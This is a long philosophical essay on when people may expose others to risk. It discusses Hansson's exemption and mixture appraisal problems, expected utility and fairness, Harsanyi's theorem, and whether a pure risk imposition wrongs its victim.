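# When may we expose others to risk? Rights, reciprocal benefit and Hansson's exemption problem

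## What does it mean to impose a risk on someone?

The ethics of risk is the branch of moral philosophy that asks when people may expose one another to harms that might not occur. The standard example is a driver who passes through a town and slightly raises the probability that a stranger who lives there will die in a traffic accident. The driver does not intend to harm the stranger and almost certainly will not, but the stranger has not agreed to the risk and may gain nothing from the trip. Most people think this trip is permissible, but that driving through the same town drunk and at twice the speed limit is not, even though that trip also usually ends without a death. A household that burns coal and a factory that emits a chemical impose similar risks on others by polluting the air.

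The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has spent much of his career on that question. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), he places the driver in the reader's own town and asks what could entitle anyone to drive there. It helps first to know what the driver is imposing, because "risk" has several meanings, and something can be a risk in one sense but not in another.

### Event, cause, probability, expectation value

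Hansson lists five common technical meanings of "risk". A risk can be an unwanted event that may or may not occur, as when we say that lung cancer is a risk smokers face. It can be the cause of such an event, as when a doctor calls smoking the biggest health risk in industrialised countries. It can be the probability of the event, as when we say that the risk of a smoking-related disease shortening a smoker's life is about 50 per cent. It can be the event's expectation value, which is its probability multiplied by some measure of how bad it would be. Decision theorists, who study how to choose rationally, also call a decision "under risk" when the person deciding knows the probabilities.

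Professional risk analysts mostly use "risk" to mean the expectation value. Hansson's example is a diving operation with 200 divers, each of whom has a probability of 0.001 of dying. The expected number of deaths is 200 × 0.001 = 0.2. This is an average, so a long series of such operations would lead to about one death for every five operations. It doesn't show how the danger is distributed among the divers. The expectation value is also 0.2 deaths if one diver works alone with a probability of 0.2 of dying, or if all 200 are aboard a boat that has a probability of 0.001 of sinking and killing everyone. Someone who calls all three "the same risk" is making a moral judgement, perhaps without noticing.

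Mathematicians have calculated expectation values since the seventeenth century, but calling the result "the risk" is a recent practice. Hansson's *Risk*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2007, substantially revised 2022), traces this usage to the Reactor Safety Study, an influential 1975 American report on nuclear power plants. Some risk analysts now regard it as the only correct use of the word. Ordinary speakers have not adopted it, according to linguistic research that Hansson cites, and most philosophers writing on risk also keep to the everyday sense, in which a risk is an unwanted event that may or may not occur. The everyday sense seems better for a moral inquiry, and we can still use "probability" and "expectation value" for the numbers.

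### When nobody knows the probability

The driver cannot say how likely this trip is to kill this particular stranger. Decision theorists call this deciding under uncertainty, which means that the relevant probabilities are unavailable or only partly available, as when a forecaster can say only that the probability of rain is between 0.1 and 0.4. In everyday usage, people distinguish risk from uncertainty differently. A walker who has no idea whether grass snakes are poisonous is uncertain about it, but she runs no risk of being poisoned by one, because grass snakes have no poison.

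Taken strictly, the decision theorists' definition covers very few decisions, because probabilities are rarely known outside cases like fair dice and fair coins. Hansson points out that people who treat a real decision as having known probabilities have chosen to simplify it. This is often harmless. Engineers have long records of how often familiar components fail and can treat those frequencies as known. For a new type of component, they have only expert estimates, which need continual updating. People who live near a new plant must also allow for the possibility that the experts are wrong, and Hansson thinks this may well be the main part of the danger for a non-expert. He does not think it is irrational to refuse to treat experts as infallible.

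How much certainty a person needs also depends on the stakes. Hansson imagines opening a revolver and checking it carefully. He might then say that he knows it is unloaded. But if somebody pointed it at his head and asked to pull the trigger, he would refuse and explain why in terms of probability, even though nothing about the revolver had changed. The example matters especially for risks to others, because the person who decides what to take for granted is often not the one who will suffer if the assumption is false.

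Sometimes nobody can tell, even afterwards, whom a risk has harmed. In another of Hansson's examples, 1,000 people come into contact with a chemical that raises the incidence of leukaemia among them from 1.0 to 1.5 per cent. About fifteen fall ill, but about ten of them would have fallen ill anyway, and nobody can find out which ten. Whoever released the chemical put 1,000 people at risk and made about five of them ill, and none of the five will ever be able to prove it. If the disease were more common and its incidence rose from 10.0 to 10.5 per cent, the number of extra victims would be the same, but the increase itself would be indistinguishable from random variation.

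### Taking a risk, accepting one, having one imposed

Hansson objects that most technical treatments of risk leave out the people involved. Risks, he writes, "do not just 'exist'; they are taken, run, or imposed." A climber on a rock face takes a risk. A passenger who gets into a car with a driver she knows to be careless accepts a risk that someone else creates. The stranger in the town has done neither, but the driver still exposes her to risk. All three people could have the same probability of dying in the same way, and a table of probabilities and outcomes would then show no difference between them.

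Such a table can also miss the intention behind an act. In his encyclopedia entry, Hansson compares throwing a brick from a high building at a person below with throwing one without first making sure that nobody is there. Suppose that the first thrower has poor aim and the second has picked a busy street, so that the probability of an injury is the same. The first has still tried to hurt someone, while the second has been reckless. Hansson argues that a probability calculus does not obviously express this difference. A thrower who first looks down and sees an empty yard behind a locked fence imposes next to no risk on anybody. A thrower who never looks may also drop the brick into an empty yard, but only by luck.

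For this reason Hansson wants moral analysis to focus more on the verb "to risk" and less on the noun. He sees the dispute over nuclear energy partly as a clash between the two. Supporters stress how small the risks are, while opponents object to the act of risking a calamity, however improbable, so the two sides could still disagree even if they accepted the same risk estimates.

A risk imposition is an act that exposes someone else to a possible harm. In a note, Hansson leaves two questions about this definition open: whether the act must raise the probability of the harm or contribute causally to it, and whether people can risk an outcome when they have no means of knowing that they contribute to it. The driver is a convenient example partly because neither question arises. Driving raises the probability of a fatal collision, the driver would be a cause of it, and everybody knows that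 driving can kill people. A household's coal smoke is a harder case because it mixes with the smoke of thousands of other chimneys. Hansson sets aside the difficulties of harms with many contributing causes and concentrates on the difficulties that come from not knowing what an act will lead to.

### Rights that can give way

The fact that the driver imposes a risk on the stranger does not by itself give her grounds for complaint, but a right would. Brink (2023), in *Two Conceptions of Rights*, treats rights as directed claims, that is, claims against particular people or institutions that they treat the holder in some ways and not in others. Each such claim corresponds to a duty that somebody owes to the holder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rights contrasts this with the duty of the rich to give to charity. A rich person who gives nothing may act wrongly, but wrongs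 nobody in particular because the money isn't owed to any particular person. Someone who breaks a promise wrongs the person who received it, and will normally owe her an apology and perhaps compensation.

Brink's main concern is an ambiguity in the idea of a right. People sometimes use the word for whatever someone turns out to be entitled to once all the arguments have been considered. Nothing can defeat a right of that kind, because anything that might have defeated it has already been taken into account. At other times, people use the word for one of those arguments, a strong and usually decisive reason that other considerations can still outweigh. Rights of this second kind are defeasible, and Brink compares them to what the British philosopher W. D. Ross in 1930 called prima facie duties, which settle what a person ought to do unless something weightier stands against them. Hansson's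 "prima facie right" against risk is a defeasible right.

A defeasible right can still be strong. Brink insists that rights are more than one minor consideration among many. On the view he describes, a surgeon may not kill one patient to save two, even if killing one person could become permissible when a very large number of lives depended on it.

Some philosophers reject this idea entirely. John Oberdiek, who has written a book on risk imposition, holds that rights are conclusions of moral argument, never premises. Specificationists reach a similar position by writing all the exceptions into the right itself. On their account, the stranger has a right against exposure to risk by careless drivers, or some more complicated right, but she never had one against exposure by careful drivers. A careful driver who passes her therefore overrides no right of hers.

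The usual test case is a pie that its owner has left to cool on a window sill and that John, who is starving, eats. Even if he was entitled to eat it, most people would expect him to apologise, and to pay for the pie if he can. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that specificationists cannot explain this debt, since on their view John took nothing that the owner had a right to keep from him. She preferred to say that John had infringed the owner's right without violating it. Specificationists have replied and the dispute continues, but the example shows why it matters whether a right is overridden or cancelled. If John's hunger overrode the owner's right, the right still exists and John owes something because of it, whereas a cancelled right would leave no debt. Frederick Schauer's *On the Rightful Deprivation of Rights* (2024) applies the same idea to law, where a speaker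 whose right to free speech rightly yields to a grave danger has still lost something.

Hansson wants the right against risk to work like the pie owner's right. His wording in 2004 varies slightly. When discussing older theories, he writes of cancelling rights when probabilities are small, but when stating his own problem he asks when the right is overridden, and he adds in a note that it need not be cancelled altogether. Hansson and Peterson (2001), in *Rights, risks, and residual obligations*, had already named five main kinds of obligation that people who put others at risk may still have: to compensate them, communicate with them, improve matters, search for knowledge and have an appropriate attitude. They argue that conscientious compliance with these obligations is an essential part of what makes the exposure acceptable. If they are right, a driver who is permitted to pass the stranger's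 house still has obligations towards her, which plausibly begin with having working brakes and valid insurance.

### Hansson's project

Hansson's *List of Publications in English* (2016) contains more than 300 articles, chapters and reviews, not all of them about risk. Many concern logic and belief revision, the formal study of how a rational agent should change its beliefs, and many others deal with toxicology, workplace safety and technology. In a 2012 review of a handbook of risk theory, Doorn described him as one of the leading philosophers in the field.

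Hansson's paper with Martin Peterson anticipated his main argument, which he presented in *Erkenntnis* in 2003. He observed that moral theories mostly deal with acts whose outcomes people can know in advance, and he called the problem of extending them to acts with unknown outcomes the "extension problem". He renamed it the "causal dilution problem" in the 2004 paper and later the "mixture appraisal problem". The last name describes the task best, since a theory that can judge each of two outcomes must also judge a mixture of them, such as a 50 per cent chance of each. In 2007 he published "Risk and ethics: three approaches", in a collection of philosophical essays on risk, and an article in *Ethical Theory and Moral Practice* that introduced hypothetical retrospection, a method of judging a decision from imagined later points of view. His short book *The Ethics of Risk* (2013) covers the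 whole subject, starting with the problems that risk causes for ethics and moving on to prudent decisions about risk and then conflicts over it.

Since 2004, Hansson has called the question about the driver the exemption problem. The problem is to determine when a person's defeasible right not to be put at risk by others is overridden. He arrived at it only after concluding that the familiar moral theories had no satisfactory way of judging mixtures, so the case for his approach depends in part on whether he was right about them.

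## Can a risky act be judged from the value of its possible outcomes?

Hansson believes it is "grossly misleading" to divide the judgement of the driver's trip between moral philosophy and decision theory. On the view he rejects, which he considers so conventional that people seldom state it, moral philosophers decide how good or bad each possible outcome would be, such as an uneventful drive or one that kills a pedestrian. Decision theorists then take those values as given and combine them with the probabilities to calculate the value of making the trip, a step that is supposed to need no further moral judgement.

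### The mixture appraisal problem

Hansson's mixture appraisal problem has a general and a probabilistic version. The general version concerns a moral theory that can already appraise acts and outcomes when their properties are well determined. The problem is how an extended form of that theory would appraise them when their properties are not well determined beforehand. Appraising something means calling it forbidden, permitted, required, good, bad, or better than something else. The probabilistic version is limited to mixtures with known probabilities, such as an even chance of outcomes X and Y.

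Hansson's real target is the assumption that the answer must follow from the verdicts on X and Y. For a mixture of outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the assumption is that some function f exists such that

value of the mixture = f(p₁, …, pₙ; v(x₁), …, v(xₙ)),

where v(x) is the value of x when x is sure to happen. Nothing else about the act can make a difference, not even whether the person in danger took the risk, like the climber, or had it imposed on her, like the stranger in the town.

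Hansson sees no good reason to believe that a risky act can be judged from the value of its possible outcomes. People make judgements about uncertain things as well as certain ones, and in many areas they have more experience of the uncertain ones. No one has ever made a car journey that was guaranteed to hurt nobody, so it would be odd to discard our judgements about ordinary journeys and rebuild them from judgements about guaranteed ones. He also argues that one set of judgements about certain outcomes can fit several incompatible sets of judgements about uncertain mixtures of those outcomes. He would therefore adjust the two kinds of judgement to each other until the tension between them eases, which he calls "consolidative reasoning".

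### Judging an act by what actually happens

Utilitarians judge acts by the total well-being they produce. Their simplest way to evaluate a mixture of possible outcomes is actualism, which assigns the mixture the utility of the outcome that actually occurs. Hansson tests this on an engineer who must decide whether to reinforce a bridge before a single, very heavy transport crosses it. Without reinforcement, the bridge has a 50 per cent chance of collapsing. She leaves it as it is, and the transport crosses safely. Actualism implies that she acted rightly, but most people would say that she did something terrible, even though no harm resulted. Hansson's deeper objection is that actualism usually makes it impossible to know what is right before acting, and we need ethics largely to guide action.

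Actualists can reply that a criterion of right differs from a decision procedure, so the engineer's act was right but she deserves blame for choosing it in a dreadful way. They must then explain how she should have chosen. Telling her to do whatever is most likely to be right would not help, because saving the money was right if the bridge would have held, reinforcing it was right if it would have fallen, and the two options were equally likely to be right.

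The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses a case from Frank Jackson that is worse for this procedure. Jill, a doctor, has three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without quite curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. A death would be so much worse than an incomplete cure that she should obviously prescribe A, even though she knows that one of the other two would have a better result. Actualists who want to give Jill any advice must find a way to weigh how bad each outcome is against how probable it is, so they face the mixture appraisal problem after all.

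### Expected utility and the long run

The standard way of weighing them is to maximise expected utility. The expected utility of an act A with possible outcomes x₁ to xₙ is

EU(A) = p₁ · u(x₁) + p₂ · u(x₂) + … + pₙ · u(xₙ),

and the rule is to choose an act for which this sum is highest. Suppose that a complete cure has a utility of 100, a partial cure 90 and the patient's death −100. Then drugs B and C each have an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while drug A has 90. The rule gives the right answer, and Jill can work it out without knowing which drug is which. Wedgwood (2023), in *Decision-Theoretic Virtue Ethics*, goes as far as to say that some kind of expectation of some kind of value is the only plausible guide to action under uncertainty that theorists have devised in three centuries.

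According to Hansson, the most common argument for using an average is that maximising expected utility is a fairly safe way to get the best results in the long run. Suppose that a region can expect 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. With so many accidents, random effects level out. If the estimates are correct, about 100 more people a year will die without the law, so a government that wants fewer deaths should make seat belts compulsory.

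The argument fails for rare events because outcomes don't level out in a single choice. One option might carry a 0.001 probability of an accident that kills 50 people, and another a 0.1 probability of an accident that kills one. The expected numbers of deaths are 0.05 and 0.1, so the rule favours the first option. But probably nobody will die whichever option we choose, and an accident under the first would kill 50 times as many people.

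A defender can treat the choice as one of many. If a government applies the same rule to all its decisions about safety equipment in cars, the total damage should be lower, even though the rule may turn out badly in a particular decision. Hansson accepts this but sees two limits. First, officials cannot consider everything at once, and the way they divide decisions into manageable groups can change the results. For example, workers exposed to radiation may get a different priority depending on whether their protection counts as a radiation issue or a workplace issue. Second, some catastrophes are too large for any group of decisions to offset. After a nuclear war, there would be no long series of other decisions to make up for it.

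Hansson is right about these limits, but expected utility theory can also be defended without appealing to the long run. Its defenders state a few axioms about single choices and prove that anyone who satisfies them chooses as if maximising the expectation of some utility function. Under one axiom, Independence, a prospect that is better than another remains better when we add the same chance of some third prospect to both. Under another, which the encyclopedia entry calls stochasticism, whether an option is permissible depends only on the possible outcomes of the available options and their probabilities. This is very close to the assumption Hansson attacks. He can reject it, but the failure of the long-run argument doesn't show that it is false.

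The axioms also change what "utility" means. In the seat-belt argument, utility is the number of lives, whereas a theorist who starts from the axioms derives utilities from choices between risky prospects. Such a theorist can therefore agree with Hansson that judgements about sure outcomes leave open several ways of ranking mixtures.

### One repairman or 10,000 neighbours

Hansson next argues that even where the long-run argument works, we need not follow it. In his example, gas is leaking in the machine room of a chemical factory, and only one person there knows how to repair the leak. If the manager sends him in, he will finish the repair, but there is a 0.9 probability that an explosion will then kill him. The manager can instead release the gas outdoors, where each of the 10,000 people nearby has a 0.001 probability of dying from it. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman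 goes in and 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 if he doesn't. If every death counts the same, the manager must send him in to maximise expected utility. Hansson replies that a rational manager might refuse, because sending the repairman in would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

These numbers seem to me a poor choice to support an argument for fairness. If the neighbours' chances are independent, the probability that they all survive is less than 1 in 20,000, so the manager would spare one man by killing about ten others who are no more willing to die than he is. Hansson claims only that refusing to send the repairman may be rational, but many people who care about fairness would still send him, or at least ask him to go.

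Hansson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a better version, in which one option gives one person a 0.9 probability of being killed and the other gives each of 100 people a probability of 0.01. The expected numbers of deaths are now 0.9 and 1.0, so maximizing expected utility still means choosing the first option. Many people would accept an extra tenth of an expected death to avoid singling somebody out for almost certain death. If the hundred risks are independent, the probability that anyone dies is also lower under the second option, at about 63 per cent rather than 90 per cent.

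Hansson's example of a polluting factory in Sweden raises another problem of fairness. The factory's economic benefits to the whole population outweigh the total risk to health, but the people next door bear all of that risk and receive much less than a proportionate share of the benefits. Expected utility, like ordinary risk-benefit analysis, adds up everyone's gains and losses without regard to who has them, so the factory is acceptable by either standard.

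The complaint is serious, but it has little to do with risk. The neighbours would have the same complaint if the factory were certain to give each of them a mild cough. They object to letting one person's gain make up for another's loss, and Hansson himself notes that utilitarianism allows this too when outcomes are certain. If another theory handled the distribution of certain harms better, we could apply its values to the factory's risks.

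### Changing the utilities

Expected utility can accommodate some caution about disasters, because the formula doesn't require fifty deaths to be exactly fifty times as bad as one. Hansson's other objection in the encyclopedia is that it rules out a common kind of such caution. Someone might prefer a 1 in 1,000 chance of one death to a 1 in 100,000 chance of fifty deaths, although the first has twice the expected number of deaths. Expected utility permits this preference if fifty deaths are more than a hundred times as bad as one. Most utilitarians would not accept that valuation, as Hansson says, but they would reject it because of their view of the value of lives, not because of the formula.

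Fairness doesn't yield to the same treatment. In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), Keeney proved that if a utility function depends only on the number of deaths and favours a more equal distribution of danger, it must also favour gambling with lives. Two people are enough to see why. Suppose that in one option the first is sure to die and the second is safe, and in the other each has an independent probability of 0.5 of dying. A person who wants equality prefers the second option, in which nobody dies with probability 0.25, one person dies with probability 0.5 and both die with probability 0.25. If u(n) is the utility of n deaths, the preference means that

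0.25 · u(0) + 0.5 · u(1) + 0.25 · u(2) > u(1),

which simplifies to u(0) − u(1) > u(1) − u(2). The first death must therefore be a greater loss than the second. Caution about disasters requires the reverse, so no curve over numbers of deaths can satisfy both of Hansson's objections. A follow-up note, *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982), found that when the two conflicted, a majority of the people asked showed aversion to catastrophes rather than a preference for equality.

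To take account of fairness, the utilities must depend on more than the number of dead. Many defenders allow this, since an outcome can include the act that led to it and the identity and motives of the person who acted. One possible outcome of the gas leak then becomes "the repairman dies after the manager chose him to bear nearly all the danger". To "consequentialize" a moral theory is to restate it in this way, as a ranking of outcomes that yields the same verdicts. A theory that forbids killing one innocent person to save several can rank every outcome in which the agent has killed below every outcome in which she has let people die. Some authors add thresholds or bounded disutilities so that such a theory can still permit small risks.

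The method shows how strong a concern for fairness has to be to justify releasing the gas. Singling out the repairman would have to be worse than 9.1 deaths, the difference between 10 and 0.9 expected deaths. In the case with 100 people, it would only have to be worse than a tenth of a death. I think this explains why the second case is more convincing, and the explanation uses only expected utility.

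*Modelling the moral dimension of decisions* (Colyvan, Cox and Steele, 2010) argues that standard decision theory can accommodate plausible versions of non-consequentialist theories, but that other versions fit less easily, so decision theory isn't necessarily neutral between moral views. A model that gives the right verdicts may still miss the reasons behind them. For example, a model can assign high utility to outcomes in which promises are kept, but someone who keeps a promise because she owes it to a friend isn't trying to bring about a high-utility outcome.

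### Doing without the average

A utilitarian can also give up expected utility. Hansson himself points out that utilitarianism in a broad sense is compatible with other rules, such as maximin, which chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In 1982 the economist Quiggin proposed a subtler rule, which orders the outcomes from worst to best and weights each by its place in the order as well as its probability. This lets a cautious person give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

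Other rules value each person's prospects separately and then add up the results. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. *VSL vs. the Social Welfare Function Approach* (Adler, Hammitt and Treich, 2013) examines prioritarian rules that apply this priority ex ante, to people's prospects before the outcome is known, and others that apply it ex post, to how people actually fare. A simple ex ante rule adds up the square roots of people's probabilities of survival. A 0.9 probability of death for one person then lowers the total by 1 − √0.1, or about 0.68, while a 0.01 probability for each of 100 people lowers it by 100 × (1 − √0.99), or about 0.50, so the rule favours spreading the danger. In the gas leak the corresponding figures are 0.68 and 5.0, so the rule still favours sending the repairman.

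The square root is arbitrary, but the rule satisfies the demand for fairness that expected utility fails to meet. It uses only probabilities and the value of sure outcomes to each person, and Quiggin's rule and maximin need nothing else either. All three are functions of the kind that Hansson says cannot exist, or at least cannot be adequate, and his objections to expected utility do not apply to them as a group.

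### Harsanyi's theorem

Defenders of expected utility can object to these alternatives by appealing to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, regard it as a strong candidate for the most important contribution to ethical theory of the last century. The theorem assumes that evaluations of prospects satisfy the axioms of expected utility, both for each individual and from the moral point of view. It also assumes ex ante Pareto, the principle that a prospect that is at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall, and is better overall if it is also better for someone. It follows that we can assign utilities to individuals so that one prospect is better overall than another exactly when the sum of the individuals' expected utilities is higher.

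Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove this with fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least. Ann's utility for an apple is a and Bob's for a strawberry is s, on scales from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. Now compare two lotteries:

- With equal chances, either Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry, or both get coconuts.
- With equal chances, either Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut, or Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

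Each person has the same prospects in both lotteries, so by ex ante Pareto the lotteries are equally good. Let x be the moral utility of giving Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, on a scale where two coconuts count as 0 and two bananas as 1. The first lottery then has a moral utility of 0.5x. The second has 0.5aw + 0.5sv, where w is the moral utility of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob, and v is the moral utility of a coconut for Ann and a banana for Bob. Since the lotteries are equally good, x = aw + sv, which is a weighted sum of the two people's utilities, a and s. If it also doesn't matter morally which of them has which level of well-being, their utilities can be measured on one scale and given equal weights.

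The theorem's implications for Hansson are clearer if we replace the fruit with lives. In the first lottery Ann and Bob live or die together, and in the second exactly one of them dies. Anyone who is especially cautious about disasters will prefer the second, and must therefore reject ex ante Pareto. Those who want to spread danger fairly will object to Independence, as the economist Peter Diamond did in 1967. If only one of two people can have some good, tossing a coin seems better than giving it to one of them outright, but Independence implies that the toss is no better when the two results are equally good.

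Both premises are hard to give up. Suppose that the repairman and his 10,000 neighbours had to choose a policy before anyone knew which of them would have his job, with each equally likely to get it. Sending in the repairman would give each of them about one eleventh of the chance of death that releasing the gas would. Loosening the premises slightly is not enough to avoid the conclusion. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that small violations of the Pareto principle still lead to something close to a weighted sum. In *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2016) prove related theorems without assuming expected utility for individuals, and the resulting rankings are still indifferent to equality both ex ante and ex post.

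Still, the theorem does not fully establish utilitarianism. Amartya Sen objected that its utilities need not measure well-being. If utility rises more slowly as well-being increases, the same sum gives priority to people who are worse off, and Harsanyi's premises lead to a form of prioritarianism. Deriving utilitarianism requires the further premise that a prospect is better for a person exactly when it contains more expected well-being. This implies that staking everything on a fair double-or-nothing bet is never worse for anyone. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk find this implausible at first, though they think an indirect argument may support it.

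The theorem also doesn't settle Hansson's question of when we may expose others to risk, because they present it as a claim about which prospects are better. Someone who believes in rights can accept that it would be better if the repairman went in and still deny that the manager may order him to go.

### Can an outcome contain the risk that led to it?

None of these replies has yet answered one of Hansson's arguments. In his encyclopedia entry, he grants that we could describe outcomes broadly enough to include rights infringements, intentions and other states of mind. But he argues that even these descriptions would leave out the moral implications of risk-taking itself, because those implications are not inherent properties of any potential outcome.

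Suppose a drunk driver races through a town and a sober driver uses an empty private road, and neither hurts anyone. Many people would say the drunk driver did something to the residents that the sober driver did not. In standard expected utility theory, however, the utility of an outcome cannot depend on how probable it was or on what else could have happened. If the two drives end in the same way, their outcomes have the same utility, and the drunk drive can be worse only because of the other ways it might have ended.

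The obvious reply is to include the danger in the description of the outcome. The drunk driver's outcome becomes "nobody is hurt, after the residents faced a serious chance of death". This description is accurate, since an outcome includes what happened along the way. We can then use expected utility to rank the drunk drive as worse even when it ends safely. To that extent Hansson's claim is too strong, because the risk is now a property of the outcome.

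We still have to assign the outcome a utility. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk place a strawberry on the utility scale by comparing a strawberry for sure with a gamble between the best and the worst fruit. We cannot do the same with the drunk driver's outcome, because a drive that was sure to hurt nobody would not have exposed the residents to a serious chance of death, so nobody can be offered that outcome for sure. Its value can only come from a judgement about how bad it is to expose people to that danger. We can include that judgement in the utilities, but we cannot derive it from them. I think this is the part of Hansson's argument that survives, and it applies to the square-root rule as much as to expected utility.

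Hansson's argument does not establish his conclusion that utilitarians have no plausible solution. In *Difficulties for Moral Theories*, a chapter of his 2013 book, he observes that few people have tried to apply moral theories systematically to risk, so he has to investigate what the theories could do rather than what they have done. Such an investigation can easily miss an option, as his treatment of fairness does. A utilitarian can also assign no value to the danger itself. On that view the drunk driver deserves blame and punishment, because drunk driving tends to kill people, but the residents who slept through it lost nothing. Utilitarians who say this don't need a way to value the danger, and Hansson can fault them only by showing that the residents have a complaint.

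## Is a person wronged by a risk that never turns into harm?

The residents slept through the drunk drive and woke up unhurt, so it is easy to doubt that they have a complaint. Philosophers usually discuss the question with a cruder example. While a woman is asleep, her housemate points a revolver at her, with one bullet in its six chambers, and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire. The housemate never does this again, and the woman never finds out.

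Thomson called a risk imposition that happens to cause no harm, like this one, a pure risk imposition. Bowen (2022) points out in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’* that the sleeper might become frightened if she heard the story the next morning, and might buy a lock or move out. The example leaves out these later effects of the act so that only the risk remains.

In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, Smith (2024) finds several signs that the housemate infringed a right. No amount of pleasure could justify what she did. The sleeper or a bystander would have been justified in using force, even extreme force, to stop her. Without a strong reason or excuse, she would also deserve punishment, perhaps severe punishment. But it is hard to say which right she infringed, because she did not shoot the sleeper and so did not infringe the sleeper's right not to be shot.

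### Is the risk itself a harm?

The simplest answer is that the housemate did harm her. This would fit with other moral ideas that already rely on harm. Mill thought that society may restrict a person's liberty only to prevent harm to others, and many theorists measure the strength of a right by how badly its holder would fare if others ignored it. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, notes that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, compensates people only for a foreseeable loss or harm, so many more acts would call for compensation if risks were harms.

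The best-known defence of this answer is Finkelstein's *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003). On Rowe's account, she starts from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's definition of a harm as a setback to someone's legitimate interests. People have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, so exposing them to such a risk sets that interest back and makes them worse off even if nothing else happens. Finkelstein supports this by arguing that, other things being equal, people would rather not have a chance of suffering harm, and that thwarting a preference is bad for the person who has it.

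Critics first asked which preferences count. People's actual preferences can be mistaken, as when someone with an undiscovered allergy wants a slice of cherry pie. But if the sleeper knew everything, she would know that the chamber was empty and would have nothing to object to. Bowen has a good reply on Finkelstein's behalf, which is to ask what the sleeper would want if she knew everything relevant that could be known before the outcome, including how many bullets were in the gun but not where the cylinder would stop. She would still want her housemate to put the gun down.

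Bowen's own objection is harder to answer. The sleeper presumably wants to avoid the risk of being shot only because she wants to avoid being shot, and she did avoid it. Similarly, if Dan wants snow in the mountains only so that he can ski, the snow does him no good when he stays at home. A defender can reply that some people want safety for its own sake. But then the housemate harms only sleepers of that kind, and what she does to a sleeper who simply wants to stay alive seems just as bad.

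Treating risks as harms also raises a problem about how to add harms up. Larger risks would presumably be larger harms. Suppose one person faces a 0.5 probability of an electric shock, another faces a 0.25 probability of the same shock, and both then receive it. If the shock counts as a harm of 100 and each risk counts as its expected value, the first person has suffered 150 and the second 125. Most people would say that they have suffered equally. Finkelstein proposes that the shock absorbs the harm of the risk, so that each has suffered 100.

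Bowen replies that the same shock would then make the first person only 50 worse off than she already was, but the second 75. This isn't decisive, because each of them is still 100 worse off than if nobody had endangered her, and that is the comparison that matters for a complaint against whoever did. The main difficulty is explaining why the earlier harm should disappear. The obvious explanation is that people mind the risk only because they mind the shock, but that makes their desire for safety like Dan's desire for snow.

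### Whose probability?

Finkelstein's argument also requires that the risk can affect the sleeper, which depends on what a probability is. A subjective probability is somebody's degree of belief that an event will happen. An objective probability is a feature of the world. Writers in this debate mostly take it to be a relative frequency, such as the proportion of tails in tosses of a fair coin, which approaches one half as the tosses continue. Rowe argues that neither kind of probability can harm anyone.

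In Rowe's first case, Beth aims a six-shooter at Adam, who doesn't notice her. She reasonably believes that she has loaded one bullet, so her degree of belief that she will kill him is one in six. But the cartridge is a blank, so there is no chance that she will. If the risk is her degree of belief, it exists only in her mind and cannot set back Adam's interests, however wicked it is of her to pull the trigger.

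In the second case, the danger is real. Beth connects a loaded gun to a lottery machine with twenty balls, and the gun will fire at Adam if number 13 comes out. Rowe asks when the risk begins to harm Adam. Before Beth starts the machine, there is no risk. While the balls are tumbling, a guardian of Adam's interests who knew all the causes at work could predict that number 13 would not come out, so she would pay nothing to remove the risk. Once the ball drops, no risk is left. This argument assumes that there can be objective chances even if earlier causes fix every outcome, and Rowe says his opponents assume this too. If the draw were undetermined, nobody could make the prediction, and a sensible guardian would pay to stop the machine. But she would be paying to prevent a shooting, which would not show that the risk was already harming Adam.

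Frequencies also raise the reference class problem. A frequency is defined for a class of events, and any particular event belongs to many classes. Kenneth Simons, who reviewed Oberdiek's book *Imposing Risk* for Jotwell in 2018, gives the example that a man's probability of dying in a car crash differs according to whether we class him as an American male, an actor born in Indiana or a regular smoker. The same problem arises with the revolver. The gun fires one time in six when people load one bullet, spin the cylinder and pull the trigger, but never when they pull the trigger on an empty chamber. The housemate did both, and we cannot tell from the frequencies which one determines the risk to the sleeper. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, concludes that imposing a risk in the frequency sense should be neither a tort nor a crime, at least if liability requires harm.

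Oberdiek solves this by choosing the description on moral grounds. People who impose risks must describe them in a way that they could justify to those exposed, using the evidence that a reasonable person would have. The housemate had no evidence about where the cylinder had stopped, so she had to treat the risk as one in six. For the same reason, a reckless driver cannot excuse himself by sincerely believing that he is safe. Oberdiek adds that risks must be given their "gravest characterization". Anyone who endangers coal miners in West Virginia, for example, must consider the risk to miners rather than the lower risk to everybody who lives in coal country. In the Jotwell review, Simons asks whether they must also consider the still higher risk to miners who are inattentive or already ill, which the rule does not settle.

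Even if Oberdiek can answer this, his solution makes the size of a risk depend on evidence, and evidence about the sleeper cannot injure her, just as Beth's belief cannot injure Adam. The housemate can use the evidence to work out what she must not do, but it doesn't show what, if anything, the sleeper lost.

### Closing off safe options

Oberdiek thinks that the sleeper did lose something, though not her health or property. He starts from the philosopher Joseph Raz's claim that people can lead autonomous lives only if they have an adequate range of acceptable options. Somebody who lays a trap on a path takes away the option of walking there safely, even if nobody sees the trap or steps in it. Imposing a risk also takes away safe options, so it limits the autonomy of the people exposed and can therefore wrong them. Oberdiek has called this loss a non-material harm, which is why Rowe and Bowen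 treat him as an ally of Finkelstein, but his argument would work equally well if he called it a wrong instead.

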